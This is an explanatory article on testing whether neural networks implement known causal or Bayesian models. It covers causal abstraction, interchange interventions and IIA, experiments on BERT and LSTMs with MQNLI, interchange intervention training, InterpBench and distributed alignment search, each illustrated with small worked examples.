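# Testing whether a neural network implements a known causal or Bayesian model

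## What it means for a network to implement a causal model

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple numerical operations. Each unit, or neuron, applies a fixed function to a weighted sum of the values before it, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. The units' values on a given input are called the network's activations. Anyone with the weights can follow every multiplication, but it is rarely possible to tell from millions of them what method the network uses, meaning which intermediate quantities it computes and how it combines them into an answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover such methods.

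In much of this research, a researcher writes down a small, readable model of how a task could be done, called the high-level model, and tests whether the network does the task the same way. The high-level model may be an ordinary algorithm, such as "add the first two numbers, then add the third", or a procedure for updating probabilities as evidence comes in. For the network to implement the high-level model, a relation called causal abstraction must hold between them. Roughly, changing a part inside the network must have the same effect as making the matching change to the high-level model.

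### Correct answers and readable activations

Suppose a network receives three whole numbers from 0 to 9, x, y and z, and always returns their correct sum. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduces its method with such a network. The network could add x and y and then add z, add y and z and then add x, or sum all three in one step. These procedures return the same total for each of the thousand possible inputs, so no test of outputs can distinguish them.

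The difference hardly matters for addition. It matters more for a network trained on a sample of some harder task, because two methods that agree on every test example can give different answers on inputs unlike those examples. The method's developers write in a post for the Stanford AI Lab that a network with perfect accuracy on the task can still be unsystematic when its internal steps are compared with the high-level model, and that ordinary testing will not reveal this.

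Researchers often examine a network's activations with a probe, a small model trained to read the value of some variable from them. If a probe recovers x + y from a hidden unit, the unit encodes that sum, but the network may not use it to compute the output. Geiger and colleagues built a network with three hidden units that demonstrates this. The units hold x + y, x + y + z and z, and the output is a weighted sum of them with weights 0, 1 and 0. A probe reads x + y from the first unit and z from the third without error, as we would expect if the network computed x + y first and then added z. But both units have an output weight of zero, so deleting them would not change the output.

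### Causal models and interventions

To define "used", we first need to define a causal model. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a set of variables, a range of possible values for each variable, and a mechanism for each variable, which is a function that gives its value from the values of the others. The high-level model for the adder has three input variables x, y and z, an intermediate variable S with the mechanism S = x + y, and an output with the mechanism S + z. No variable in this model depends on itself through a chain of others, so the inputs determine the values of all the other variables.

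An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. If we set S to 9, S no longer depends on x and y, but the output still depends on S. For inputs (1, 2, 3), the model normally returns 6, but with S held at 9 it returns 12. Two causal models can return the same output for every input and still return different outputs when we intervene on an intermediate variable.

A neural network fits this definition because each neuron is a variable whose mechanism is its weighted sum followed by its fixed function. Networks are unusually convenient for causal research because an experimenter can set any neuron to any value, exactly and repeatedly, whereas an economist can rarely set one quantity in an economy and hold the rest of the world still. Testing whether a network implements a high-level model therefore means comparing two causal models, one with a handful of variables and one with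 thousands or millions.

### Bayesian networks and posteriors

The causal models above are deterministic. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) uses a definition from Judea Pearl's work that includes randomness. Some variables are exogenous, meaning that factors outside the model determine their values, and those values follow a probability distribution. The mechanisms carry this randomness to the other variables.

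A Bayesian network describes such randomness more compactly. It is a directed graph without cycles whose nodes are random variables, together with a probability distribution for each variable given its parents, the variables with arrows into it. The joint probability of all the variables is the product of these separate distributions. Take an example that Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes via a Context-Invariant Mechanism*, use in their experiments: a cause X with two effects, each variable taking the value plus or minus. The joint distribution is

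$$P(x, y_1, y_2) = P(x)\,P(y_1 \mid x)\,P(y_2 \mid x).$$

The cause, X, is plus half of the time, and each of its two effects matches it with probability p. This model is a causal Bayesian network if its arrows also predict the results of interventions. Forcing X to plus would then shift both effects, but forcing an effect to plus would not change X.

The posterior is the probability distribution over an unobserved variable given some observations. With p = 0.8, seeing one effect at plus raises the probability that X is plus from 0.5 to 0.8. If the second effect is also plus, the odds become 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, a probability of about 0.94. If the second effect is minus, the two observations cancel and the probability returns to 0.5. The arithmetic is simplest in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that X is plus divided by the probability that it is minus. Each plus adds log(p/(1 − p))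 to a running total and each minus subtracts it. This total contains all the information that the effects give about X.

### Intervening and translating in either order

The theory that relates causal models at different levels of detail predates its use on neural networks. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) asked when a coarse causal model and a fine one describe the same system, and they used an example from medicine to show how a coarse model can fail. Researchers once treated total blood cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but some trials found that raising it increased the disease and others found the reverse. Total cholesterol includes LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects, so a diet that raises LDL and a diet that raises HDL look like the same intervention on the total but lead to opposite results. No causal model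 that uses only total cholesterol to predict heart disease can be correct for both diets.

Their remedy was a consistency requirement that later work has kept in one form or another. Write L for the low-level model (here, the network) and H for the high-level model. Two translations connect them. The function τ takes a complete state of L, with a value for every variable, to a state of H; the function ω takes an intervention on L to an intervention on H. Let L with the subscript i be the low-level model after intervention i, and let "Solve" stand for the values that all variables then take. The condition, in the deterministic form that Geiger and colleagues gave it in 2025, is that for every intervention i that ω can translate,

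$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i)\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big).$$

On the left, the experimenter intervenes on the network, lets it run, and translates the resulting state into high-level terms. On the right, the experimenter translates the intervention, applies it to the high-level model, and runs that model. Both routes must end in the same state. This is called the "commuting condition" because two operations commute when their order makes no difference. The two translations must also cover every state of the high-level model and every intervention under consideration, so that every part of that model has a match in the network.

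Rubenstein and colleagues stated the requirement for probability distributions over states and called a model that meets it an exact transformation. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, objected that this definition is too permissive, because a convenient choice of distribution or of ω, which the definition left free, can hide real differences between two models. They proposed a series of stricter definitions. The first change was to require agreement for each setting of the outside factors, whatever their distribution. The second was to derive ω from τ, so that the translation of interventions can't be chosen separately.

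Their election example shows which interventions have a high-level counterpart under the derived ω. Ninety-nine voters are split into three groups of 33, and the high-level model keeps only the number of votes in favour within each group. Fixing all 33 votes in a group fixes its total, so this intervention has a high-level counterpart. Fixing only one member's vote in favour leaves the group's total anywhere between 1 and 33, so no high-level intervention matches it and the commuting condition does not apply. The same holds in a neural network when an experimenter overwrites only a few of the neurons that together carry a variable.

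### Separate neurons for separate variables

Constructive abstraction is the strictest notion in the series, and Beckers and Halpern expected it to be the most useful in practice. It requires an alignment: a division of the low-level variables into disjoint groups, one non-empty group for each high-level variable and one group, possibly empty, of leftovers that the high-level model ignores. (The word has nothing to do here with the alignment of AI systems with human values.) Each group has its own function that converts the group's values into a value of its high-level variable. If π with the subscript k is the function for the k-th variable, and v with the subscript k is the state of its group, then

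$$\tau(v) = \big(\pi_1(v_1), \ldots, \pi_n(v_n)\big).$$

The high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the network if the commuting condition holds for this τ and its corresponding ω.

The definition suits neural networks for two reasons. First, a group may contain many neurons, so the hypothesis can be about a whole vector of activations. Second, the high-level model can omit connections between groups. A fully connected network can therefore have a sparse abstraction, provided that the omitted connections make no difference under the interventions being considered.

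Later work has mostly generalised the idea. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) restates the theory in terms of category theory and describes strong abstraction as a relaxation in which high-level variables need not match clusters of low-level ones. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) still treats constructive abstraction as perhaps the paradigm case and singles it out as useful for AI models.

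The requirement for disjoint groups is often hard to meet in networks, because one concept may be spread over neurons that also carry others. Geiger and colleagues (2025) handle this case by using an invertible function to re-express the activations in new coordinates, then aligning variables with those coordinates instead of with neurons. The function can be a rotation, which picks out directions that cut across many neurons. The choice of which functions to allow matters, because with no restriction the relation becomes trivial. Geiger and colleagues also describe in causal terms a range of techniques that interpretability researchers had developed separately, including activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another.

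### Swapping the partial sum

This kind of copying is the basic test of causal abstraction. An interchange intervention runs a model on one input, the base, while setting one of its internal parts to the value that part takes on another input, the source. The experimenter makes the swap in both the network and the high-level model and compares their outputs. One advantage over setting the part to arbitrary numbers is that it receives only values it takes on real inputs, and the high-level counterparts of those values are known.

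If the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6), then S in the high-level model is 3 on the base and 9 on the source. Replacing the base's value of S with the source's gives an output of 9 + 3 = 12.

A second network has two hidden units, x + y and z, and outputs their sum, and it passes the test. The units hold 3 and 3 on the base and 9 and 6 on the source. If the experimenter aligns S with the first unit and replaces that unit's base value with its source value, the units hold 9 and 3 and the output is 12, as predicted. For any base and any source, with source values written with primes, the swapped network returns (x′ + y′) + z, as does the high-level model. Swapping the second unit gives x + y + z′, which matches a swap of z in the high-level model.

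A second network adds equally well, but its hidden units compute x and y + z. These units have values 1 and 5 on the base input and 4 and 11 on the source input. Replacing the first unit's base value with its source value gives 4 + 5 = 9, whereas the high-level model gives 12. The network therefore doesn't implement the high-level model when S is aligned with its first unit.

No alignment of S with these hidden units can work, because the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2) produce the same hidden values, 1 and 5, although S is 3 for one and 4 for the other. Aligning S with the second unit and swapping that unit does give the right answer, 1 + 11 = 12, but only because z exceeds x by 2 in both inputs. With (4, 5, 7) as the source, the high-level model still gives 12 and the network gives 13. A single successful swap is therefore weak evidence. The network does implement a different high-level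 model, which adds y and z first and then adds x. Whether a network passes the test always depends on the stated model and alignment.

The network that gave a misleading probe result also fails. Its first unit holds x + y, but changing that unit's value from 3 to 9 leaves the output at 6.

### From exact abstraction to a score

Even one exception among a million pairs of inputs breaks the commuting condition, and trained networks rarely satisfy it exactly. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, argued that scientific models in general are also inexact. The ideal gas law, for example, is slightly wrong about every real gas but still predicts very well what happens when someone heats or compresses one. They therefore measured the distance between the results of the condition's two routes, and used the largest distance over all interventions to measure how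 close the approximation is.

The largest distance is one choice among several. In the general version of Geiger and colleagues, the researcher picks a measure of similarity between two high-level states, a probability distribution P over interventions, and a statistic, such as the maximum or the average, that reduces the results to one number. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the special case in which similarity is 1 when the outputs are equal and 0 otherwise, and the statistic is the average:

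$$\mathrm{IIA} = \mathbb{E}_{i \sim P}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{out}\big(\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i))\big) = \mathrm{out}\big(\mathrm{Solve}(H_{\omega(i)})\big)\big]\Big].$$

"Out" keeps only the output variable, and the bold 1 is 1 if the equation inside holds and 0 otherwise. IIA is the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the high-level model give the same output. If base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy.

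We can calculate the score for each of the three adders by counting cases, assuming that every digit from 0 to 9 is equally likely, the base and source are drawn independently, and only S is swapped.

| Hidden units | Unit aligned with S | Correct sums | Output after the example swap (high-level model: 12) | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + y; z | x + y | 100% | 12 | 100% |
| x; y + z | x | 100% | 9 | 10% |
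| x + y; x + y + z; z (only the second affects the output) | x + y | 100% | 6 | 6.7% |

The second network matches the high-level model only when base and source have the same y, which is one time in ten. The failure can also be measured by how far off the output is, which is 3.3 on average and 9 at worst. A rare but large error can go unnoticed in the average, but it sets the maximum, which can make a model look bad even if it is nearly always right.

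The third row shows why middling scores call for caution. The aligned unit has no influence on the output, yet it scores 6.7% because base and source sometimes have the same value of x + y. Such coincidences are uncommon here because x + y has 19 possible values, from 0 to 18. In a task with two possible answers, an inert unit could score 50% or more, since many swaps should leave the answer unchanged. An IIA of 60% therefore means little unless we know what an irrelevant part of the network would score on the same swaps.

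The choice of high-level model matters just as much. A model with only an input and an output is an abstraction of any network that gets the answers right, so the test is harder than a test of accuracy only if the model has intermediate variables. IIA for one variable is evidence about that variable only.

### The causes behind the data and the causes inside the network

Mohammadpour and Franke distinguish two senses of "causal" that are easily confused. Behind-data causality concerns the process in the world that produced the training data, and whether the network represents that process and uses the representation. Within-model causality concerns which parts of the network's own computation cause which others. The tests described so far all concern within-model causality.

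The two are easy to confuse when the data have a simple structure. Mohammadpour and Franke give as examples earlier studies by Rohekar and colleagues and by Nichani and colleagues of small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In those studies, each token (a word or symbol in a sequence) depended only on the token a fixed number of places before it. A transformer's attention mechanism determines which earlier positions feed into the current one. For such data, an attention pattern that tracks the useful position matches the process that generated the data by design, so the experiments could not show whether the network had learned about causes or about positions.

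Researchers in causal inference often want to answer questions about the world. Xia and Bareinboim train models with a separate small neural network for each variable, connected according to a causal diagram that the researcher supplies. In one of their examples, an economist wants to know how raising a country's GDP would affect average income. The causal structure is built into the connections, so researchers don't have to search for it in the activations. They still can't be sure that the model is right about the economy, and observational data alone cannot in general determine what an intervention would do.

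With Bayesian models, the two structures can run in opposite directions. In the common-cause example, the process that generates the data runs from X to its two effects, but a network that predicts X after seeing the effects has to work from them back to a belief about X. The high-level model to test against the network's activations is therefore the inference procedure, a deterministic causal model in which each observed effect adds to or subtracts from a running total of log-odds, and the total determines the predicted probability. A table that stored the correct probability for every combination of observations would give identical predictions, but it would contain no running total for an experimenter to swap.

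## Testing a tree of variables in a sentence-inference model

Between 2020 and 2022, a group centred on Stanford extended interchange interventions from toy adders to trained language networks. The networks performed natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" label). In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) first studied BERT, a language model pretrained on ordinary text, using sentences that combine negation with pairs of words in which one word's meaning includes the other's. On subsets of these sentences, interventions inside BERT had the same effects as interventions in a simple algorithm for the task. A year later, Geiger and colleagues tested networks against a high-level model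 with a tree of intermediate variables.

### The tree behind the labels

The dataset, Multiply Quantified Natural Language Inference (MQNLI), comes from *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues, 2019). Every sentence follows a template of quantifier, adjective, noun, negation, adverb, verb, quantifier, adjective, noun. The quantifiers are "every", "not every", "some" and "no". The adjectives, adverbs and negation are optional, and each class of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs has 100 words. This allows more than 10²⁶ sentence pairs. Two different nouns in the same position always count as unrelated, as do different verbs, adjectives or adverbs, so the difficulty comes almost entirely from the logical words.

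A tree of small steps gives the correct label for any pair of sentences. Its leaves are the 18 word positions, nine from each sentence. The tree first compares the words in matching positions, then combines the results into relations between longer and longer phrases, up to the whole sentences. Two phrases can be related in seven ways, including equivalence, entailment, reverse entailment and independence.

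The premise "Every tall kid happily kicks every rock" entails the hypothesis "No tall kid does not kick some large rock". Large rocks are rocks, so the relation between "rock" and "large rock" is reverse entailment. Kicking every rock entails kicking some large rock (the dataset assumes that large rocks exist), and kicking happily entails kicking, so the premise's verb phrase entails "kicks some large rock". The hypothesis negates that phrase, so the two verb phrases cannot both be true of the same kid. If the premise's verb phrase is true of every tall kid, the hypothesis's verb phrase is true of no tall kid, which is what the hypothesis states.

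In the hardest version of the dataset, a network trains on 500,000 pairs chosen to cover every combination of inputs that each step of the tree can receive, with as little redundancy as possible. A learner that memorised the steps would get every test pair right, but one that memorised whole sentences would fail on new ones.

### BERT and an LSTM

Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on this version. They also trained a bidirectional LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word in both directions, from random starting weights. Both fitted the training pairs almost perfectly. On the test pairs, BERT scored 88.5% and the LSTM 46.3%, where guessing would score about 33%. Without pretraining, BERT's architecture reached only about 49%. In the 2019 experiments, no general-purpose network had averaged above 54%, and only networks wired in the shape of the tree had done better,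 at 80% and 90%. BERT's high score therefore gave reason to suspect that it had learned something like the tree.

During training, BERT and the LSTM also received pairs of matching phrases, such as "rock" and "large rock", labelled with the correct relation. Geiger and colleagues found that BERT's test accuracy fell to 54.5% without these extra examples. BERT had thus learned the values of the tree's variables as answers to separate questions, so any trace of the tree inside it did not arise from training on sentences alone. But a network that can answer a question about two phrases doesn't necessarily compute that answer when it judges two sentences. The LSTM received the same extra examples and still failed the test.

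### Swapping one relation at a time

The researchers tested each node separately by reducing the tree to a model with the words as input, that node as the only intermediate variable, and the label as output. One such model computes the relation between the two object noun phrases, then uses it and the remaining words to get the label. If the network passes the test for this model, that is evidence about that one relation only. Passing separate tests for several nodes would not show that the nodes feed into one another as they do in the tree.

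The next step was to guess where in the network each relation might be. BERT has 12 layers, each of which produces a vector of 768 numbers for every token, and a candidate location was one whole vector. Trying every vector for every node would have taken too long, so the researchers mostly used those at the tokens the node depends on. For the object noun phrases, these tokens are the two adjectives and two nouns. The researchers also included the special tokens that mark the start of the input and the sentence boundaries. This left dozens of candidates per node. The search needed 154 runs, one for each combination of 14 nodes and 11 layers, and each run took more than an hour on average.

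This example of a swap is simplified from one in the paper. The base is "Some happy baker eats" and "No baker eats", a contradiction in which the first noun phrase entails the second. The source is "Every baker eats" and "Some happy baker eats", an entailment in which the second noun phrase entails the first. Replacing the base's noun-phrase relation with the source's gives the label for "Some baker eats" and "No happy baker eats", which is neutral. If the network stores this relation at the chosen location, copying the source's vector from there into the base run should change the answer from contradiction to neutral. Neither input has that label, so repeating the answer to either one would fail the test.

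Write C for the reduced tree model with node n, F for the network, ℓ for the location, e for the base and e′ for the source. A swap succeeds if

$$C^{\,n \leftarrow e'}(e) = F^{\,\ell \leftarrow e'}(e),$$

where the superscript says which part takes its value from e′.

### Sets of examples without exceptions

The reduced model is an abstraction of the network if this equation holds for every pair of examples. The network gets 11% of the test wrong, so nobody expected it to meet that condition. Geiger and colleagues looked for the largest set of examples within which the equation always holds, rather than averaging over all swaps, as IIA does.

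They sampled 1,000 examples that the network labelled correctly and ran the swap on all one million ordered pairs at each location. They then treated the examples as points in a graph and joined two points if the swap succeeded in both directions. The abstraction holds exactly within a clique, which is a set of points that are all joined to one another. A high count of successful swaps does not show that the abstraction holds exactly on any sizeable set of examples, because every such set may still contain failures.

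An unused location could still produce a large clique, since swaps there succeed whenever the tree predicts no change. The researchers therefore counted only cliques containing at least one pair for which the tree predicts a different label after the swap. This rules out locations with no influence, but it is a weak requirement because one such pair is enough even in a clique of 383 examples, which contains 73,153 pairs.

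The table gives the largest clique at any location, as a percentage of the 1,000 examples.

| Relation between the two sentences' … | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| subject quantifiers | 0.7 | 13.1 |
| subject adjectives | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| subject nouns | 1.2 | 5.5 |
| subject noun phrases | 1.0 | 6.7 |
| negations | 0.7 | 21.4 |
| adverbs | 1.4 | 7.9 |
| verbs | 0.4 | 11.4 |
| verbs with adverbs | 0.4 | 11.4 |
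| object quantifiers | 0.9 | 7.3 |
| object adjectives | 0.9 | 14.1 |
| object nouns | 0.7 | 8.8 |
| object noun phrases | 0.7 | 38.3 |
| negated verb phrases | 0.9 | 11.8 |

BERT's best result was for the object noun phrases, at the fourth layer above the premise's object adjective. On 383 of the 1,000 examples, the vector there behaved exactly like the relation between those phrases. The LSTM did not exceed 2.5% for any node. BERT has more layers, so its best result was chosen from more locations, but this seems unlikely to explain a difference as large as 38.3% against 0.7%.

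The evidence for the tree is still partial. Even the best variable fits far less than half of the sample, and most of the others fit less than 15%. Each clique was also selected because its swaps succeeded, so we can't predict from its size alone which new sentences will behave the same way.

Geiger and colleagues also checked whether slightly different variables would fit as well as the object noun phrases. They built about twenty alternatives by removing one or two of the four words from the variable or adding a word from elsewhere in the sentences. None produced a larger clique. Some reached only around 9%, but adding the premise's subject noun gave 37.2%, just 11 examples fewer than the original. The experiment is therefore good evidence against some alternatives but very weak evidence against the one that adds the subject noun.

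### What probes and attribution could tell

The same study used two more common methods on BERT. The first was probing, in which the researchers trained simple linear classifiers on the activations from 12,800 examples to predict each relation. They also computed selectivity, which is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of a similar probe trained on arbitrary labels. This subtracts the part of the probe's accuracy that comes from memorising.

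Probes detected the relation between the object noun phrases at nearly every location tested, and selectivity showed much the same pattern. But swaps that should change the label had the effect the tree predicts at only a few of these locations. For quantifiers and negation, selectivity was close to zero because there are so few word pairs that a probe can memorise arbitrary labels as well as the real ones. Selectivity therefore did not show whether BERT used the relation between the negations, which had the second-largest clique.

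Attribution methods measure how much each part of a network contributes to an output. Unlike probes, they can measure causal effects. The study used integrated gradients, which moves an input in a straight line from a neutral baseline b to its actual value x and adds up the effect of small changes in one coordinate along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(b + \alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

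F is the network's output and i is the coordinate. For sentence pairs that differ in exactly one position, the researchers expected the activations above the differing words to matter more than those above matching words, and integrated gradients confirmed this. High attribution scores also tended to occur where swaps had succeeded.

But measuring how much a unit influences the output doesn't show which variable it represents. Geiger and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that adds four numbers, using one hidden unit for the sum of the first two and another for the sum of the last two. On the input (3, 4, 5, 2), both units hold 7 and both receive an attribution of 7, so we can't use the scores to determine which unit holds which sum. We can determine it by replacing a unit's value with the one it takes on a different input. With values from (1, 1, 6, 6), replacing the first unit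 gives 2 + 7 = 9 and replacing the second gives 7 + 12 = 19, as the corresponding high-level models predict.

The two methods can still help find an alignment. The Stanford AI Lab post recommends using attribution to discard locations that have no influence and probes to find those where a variable is likely to be, which leaves fewer candidates for the swap test.

### Training a network to pass the swap test

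Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, turned the test into a training method called interchange intervention training, or IIT. The researcher chooses a high-level model C and assigns each variable V to a set of neurons Π(V). Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

$$\sum_{b,s}\mathrm{Loss}\Big(\mathrm{IntInv}(C,b,s,V),\;\mathrm{IntInv}(N_\theta,b,s,\Pi(V))\Big).$$

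IntInv is the output for base b after a swap from source s. In each training step, the high-level model performs the swap, and its output becomes the correct answer. The network performs the matching swap, and the loss measures how far its output is from that answer. Gradients flow back through the network's runs on both the base and the source, so the weights that produce the swapped activations get two updates. Training also keeps the ordinary loss on unmodified inputs.

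Each term in the sum is zero or positive, so if the sum is zero, every swap gives the predicted output and C (with V as its only intermediate variable) is an abstraction of the network. The loss can stay above zero even when the network passes every swap, because the usual losses keep falling as the network's confidence in a correct answer increases.

A small example shows what this training corrects. A network receives two truth values, p and q, coded as 1 and 0, and must return true only if both are true. Its first hidden unit computes 0.45p + 0.05q and its second 0.05p + 0.5q, and it returns true if their sum exceeds 1. This gives the right answer for all four inputs. The high-level model has one variable for p and one for q, aligned with the first and second units. If we take (true, true) as the base and swap in the first unit's value from (true, false), the high-level output stays true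 because p is true in both inputs. But the first unit loses q's contribution and drops from 0.5 to 0.45, so the sum falls from 1.05 to 1 and the network returns false. Six of the 32 swaps fail in this way, so the IIA is 81.25%. One IIT update raised it to 100% without changing the network's answers on ordinary inputs.

The researchers then tried IIT on three larger tasks. In the first, a network sees four handwritten digits in a grid. The top-left digit determines which of the other three to report. Training leaves out certain digits at each of those three positions, and the test checks whether the network can handle them there.

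| Training method | Test accuracy (%) | Test IIA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0 | 20.6 |
| Standard, plus predicting the variables from the aligned activations | 0.0 | 20.5 |
| Extra training images made by swapping digits between grids | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| IIT | 93.9 | 94.9 |
| IIT, plus predicting the variables | 96.0 | 96.6 |
| IIT without swaps between different positions | 0.1 | 16.9 |

The method in the second row is close to training a probe and the network together. It made the digits easier to read from the activations but did not help the network use them on the test. The last row shows that IIT's success depended on an extra assumption. The high-level model treats a digit as the same kind of thing wherever it appears, so the researchers also swapped activations between positions. When they swapped only within a position, the network failed as badly as under standard training.

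The second task was to follow commands in a grid world, and the gains were uneven. On commands with new combinations of size and shape, accuracy rose from 42% to 66% with IIT, and to 75% when the network also learned to predict the variables. On commands whose target lay in a direction left out of training, accuracy rose from 0% to only 0.3% with IIT, and to 15% with the added predictions.

For the third task, MQNLI, the researchers trained BERT to store the relation between the two quantified verb phrases, such as "happily eats some stale bread" and "eat some bread", above the premise's verb. When they placed this variable at the sixth layer or later, test accuracy and IIA were both close to 100%. Earlier layers gave lower accuracy. The researchers also tried adding sentence pairs made by exchanging verb phrases between examples and labelling the results with the tree. This gave perfect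 accuracy but very low IIA, so BERT could learn to answer correctly without storing the relation where the researchers looked for it.

### Networks with a known answer

IIT can produce a positive control, a network in which a method for finding variables should succeed. If a new method fails on a network trained with IIT to an IIA of 100%, the method is probably at fault. A failure on an ordinarily trained network is harder to interpret, because the variable may not exist there. IIT can't show how such a network does a task, though, because the researcher imposes the structure during IIT.

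Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *InterpBench* that plain IIT makes an imperfect control. It trains only the parts of the network that the researcher has aligned with a variable, and other parts can still compute some of the answer. They added a second loss that penalises the network if swapping any unaligned part changes its answer. With this stricter training they built 86 small transformers whose internal structure is known, at least for inputs like those in training.

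Researchers can use the collection to settle questions that ordinary networks leave open. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of its transformers to compare methods that search for the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour. One method, ACDC, did clearly better than subnetwork probing applied to nodes, whereas an earlier comparison had been much less clear.

### Variables in preassigned places

In all the experiments from 2020 to 2022, the researchers had to choose the neurons for a variable before testing or training. In the MQNLI tests, a variable had to occupy one whole vector. In the grid-world task, the researchers divided a 75-number vector into three equal blocks, for the target's size, colour and shape. IIT can train a network to keep each variable in its assigned neurons, though Geiger and colleagues found that the choice of neurons substantially affected IIT's performance. Ordinary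 training does not enforce these assignments. If a network spreads a variable over neurons it shares with others, swapping a preassigned block transfers parts of other variables or misses part of the intended one.

A low score in these tests could therefore mean either that the network did not use the variable or that the researcher had looked in the wrong place. Trying every set of neurons was impossible. Distributed alignment search (DAS), published in 2023, learns which directions in a layer's activations to swap, so researchers do not have to choose the neurons in advance.

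## Finding variables spread over many neurons in an equality task

The values of a layer's n neurons can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis for each neuron. The tests described so far matched each variable to some of these axes, but a network can also store a variable along a direction that slants between them. The next layer can use a slanting direction as well as an axis, because it takes weighted sums of all the neurons' values, and a weighted sum measures how far the point lies along some direction. A change in such a variable changes several neurons at once, and a change in another variable may affect the same neurons. Paul Smolensky described such distributed representations in 1986. *RAVEL* (2024) tested how well interpretability methods separate the attributes of an entity inside the language model Llama2-7B, and got its best results from a method that looks for directions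 instead of single neurons.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DAS using a small network whose two hidden neurons each carry part of both variables.

### A correct network that fails neuron by neuron

The task is the one from the small Boolean example of IIT: return true only if p and q are both true. The high-level model is also the same, with V₁ as the copy of p, V₂ as the copy of q, and "V₁ and V₂" as the output. This network's hidden units and output are

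$$h_1 = 0.94\,p - 0.34\,q,\qquad h_2 = 0.34\,p + 0.94\,q,\qquad O = h_1 + h_2 - 1.8,$$

where 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, rounded. The network returns true if O is above zero, which gives the right answer for all four inputs.

| p | q | h₁ | h₂ | O | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | false |
| 0 | 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| 1 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
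| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

Suppose we align V₁ with the first unit and V₂ with the second, then swap V₁, using (false, true) as the base and (true, true) as the source. In the high-level model, V₁ becomes true and V₂ is already true, so the output is true. In the network, the first unit goes from −0.34 to 0.60 and the second stays at 0.94, so O is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26 and the answer is false. The swap fails because p adds 0.94 to O through the first unit and 0.34 through the second, and copying the first unit transfers only the 0.94.

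Two of the 32 possible swaps of a single unit fail under this alignment. If we instead align V₁ with the second unit and V₂ with the first, ten fail. An experimenter who considered only alignments that give each variable its own neurons would therefore conclude that the network does not implement the high-level model.

The conclusion changes if we turn the axes by 20 degrees before swapping. Multiplying the hidden values by a rotation matrix R gives new coordinates:

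$$\begin{bmatrix} y_1\\ y_2\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.94 & 0.34\\ -0.34 & 0.94\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} h_1\\ h_2\end{bmatrix}.$$

This rotation undoes the one that the network's first weights perform, so y₁ equals p and y₂ equals q on every input. The base now has coordinates (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 1). Rotating back gives hidden values of 0.60 and 1.28, so O is 0.08 and the answer is true, as the high-level model predicts. All 32 swaps pass in these coordinates. The experimenter has changed only what to copy, not the network.

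### Learning the rotation

In this example we can work out the right rotation from the weights. For a trained network nobody knows it in advance, so DAS learns it from examples. The researcher trains the network on its task, then freezes its weights, chooses a layer, and decides how many of the rotated coordinates to give each variable. The search then repeats five steps:

1. Run the network on a base input and one or more source inputs, and record the chosen layer's activations on each.
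2. Multiply all these activations by the current matrix R.
3. In the base's rotated activations, replace the coordinates assigned to each swapped variable with those from its source.
4. Rotate back with the inverse of R, put the result in place of the layer's activations, and let the rest of the network run.
5. Compare the network's output with the output of the high-level model after the matching swap, and adjust R by gradient descent to reduce the difference.

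R must be orthogonal, which means that it keeps all lengths and angles. Its inverse is then simply its transpose. Write h with the subscript b for the layer's activations on the base and h with the subscript s_j for those on the source for the j-th variable. The rotated space divides into perpendicular subspaces, Y₁ to Y_k for the k variables and Y₀ for everything that should stay as it was. The activations after the swap are

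$$h^{*} = R^{-1}\Big(\mathrm{Proj}_{Y_0}(R\,h_b) + \sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{Proj}_{Y_j}(R\,h_{s_j})\Big),$$

where "Proj" keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the named subspace. For a single variable there is a shorter form, which the research note *What is DAS doing?* derives. If P is the matrix that projects the original activations onto the variable's subspace and I is the identity matrix, then

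$$h^{*} = (I-P)\,h_b + P\,h_s.$$

In the Boolean network, the source and the base differ by (0.94, 0.34), which lies entirely along the direction for p. The swap therefore adds 0.94 to the first neuron and 0.34 to the second. The short form also shows that any two rotations that pick out the same subspace produce the same swap, so DAS can't determine which axes to use within it.

The loss that R must reduce is

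$$\mathcal{L}(R) = \sum_{b,\,s_1,\ldots,s_k}\mathrm{CE}\Big(\mathrm{IntInv}(C, b, s_1,\ldots,s_k),\; N_{h \leftarrow h^{*}}(b)\Big).$$

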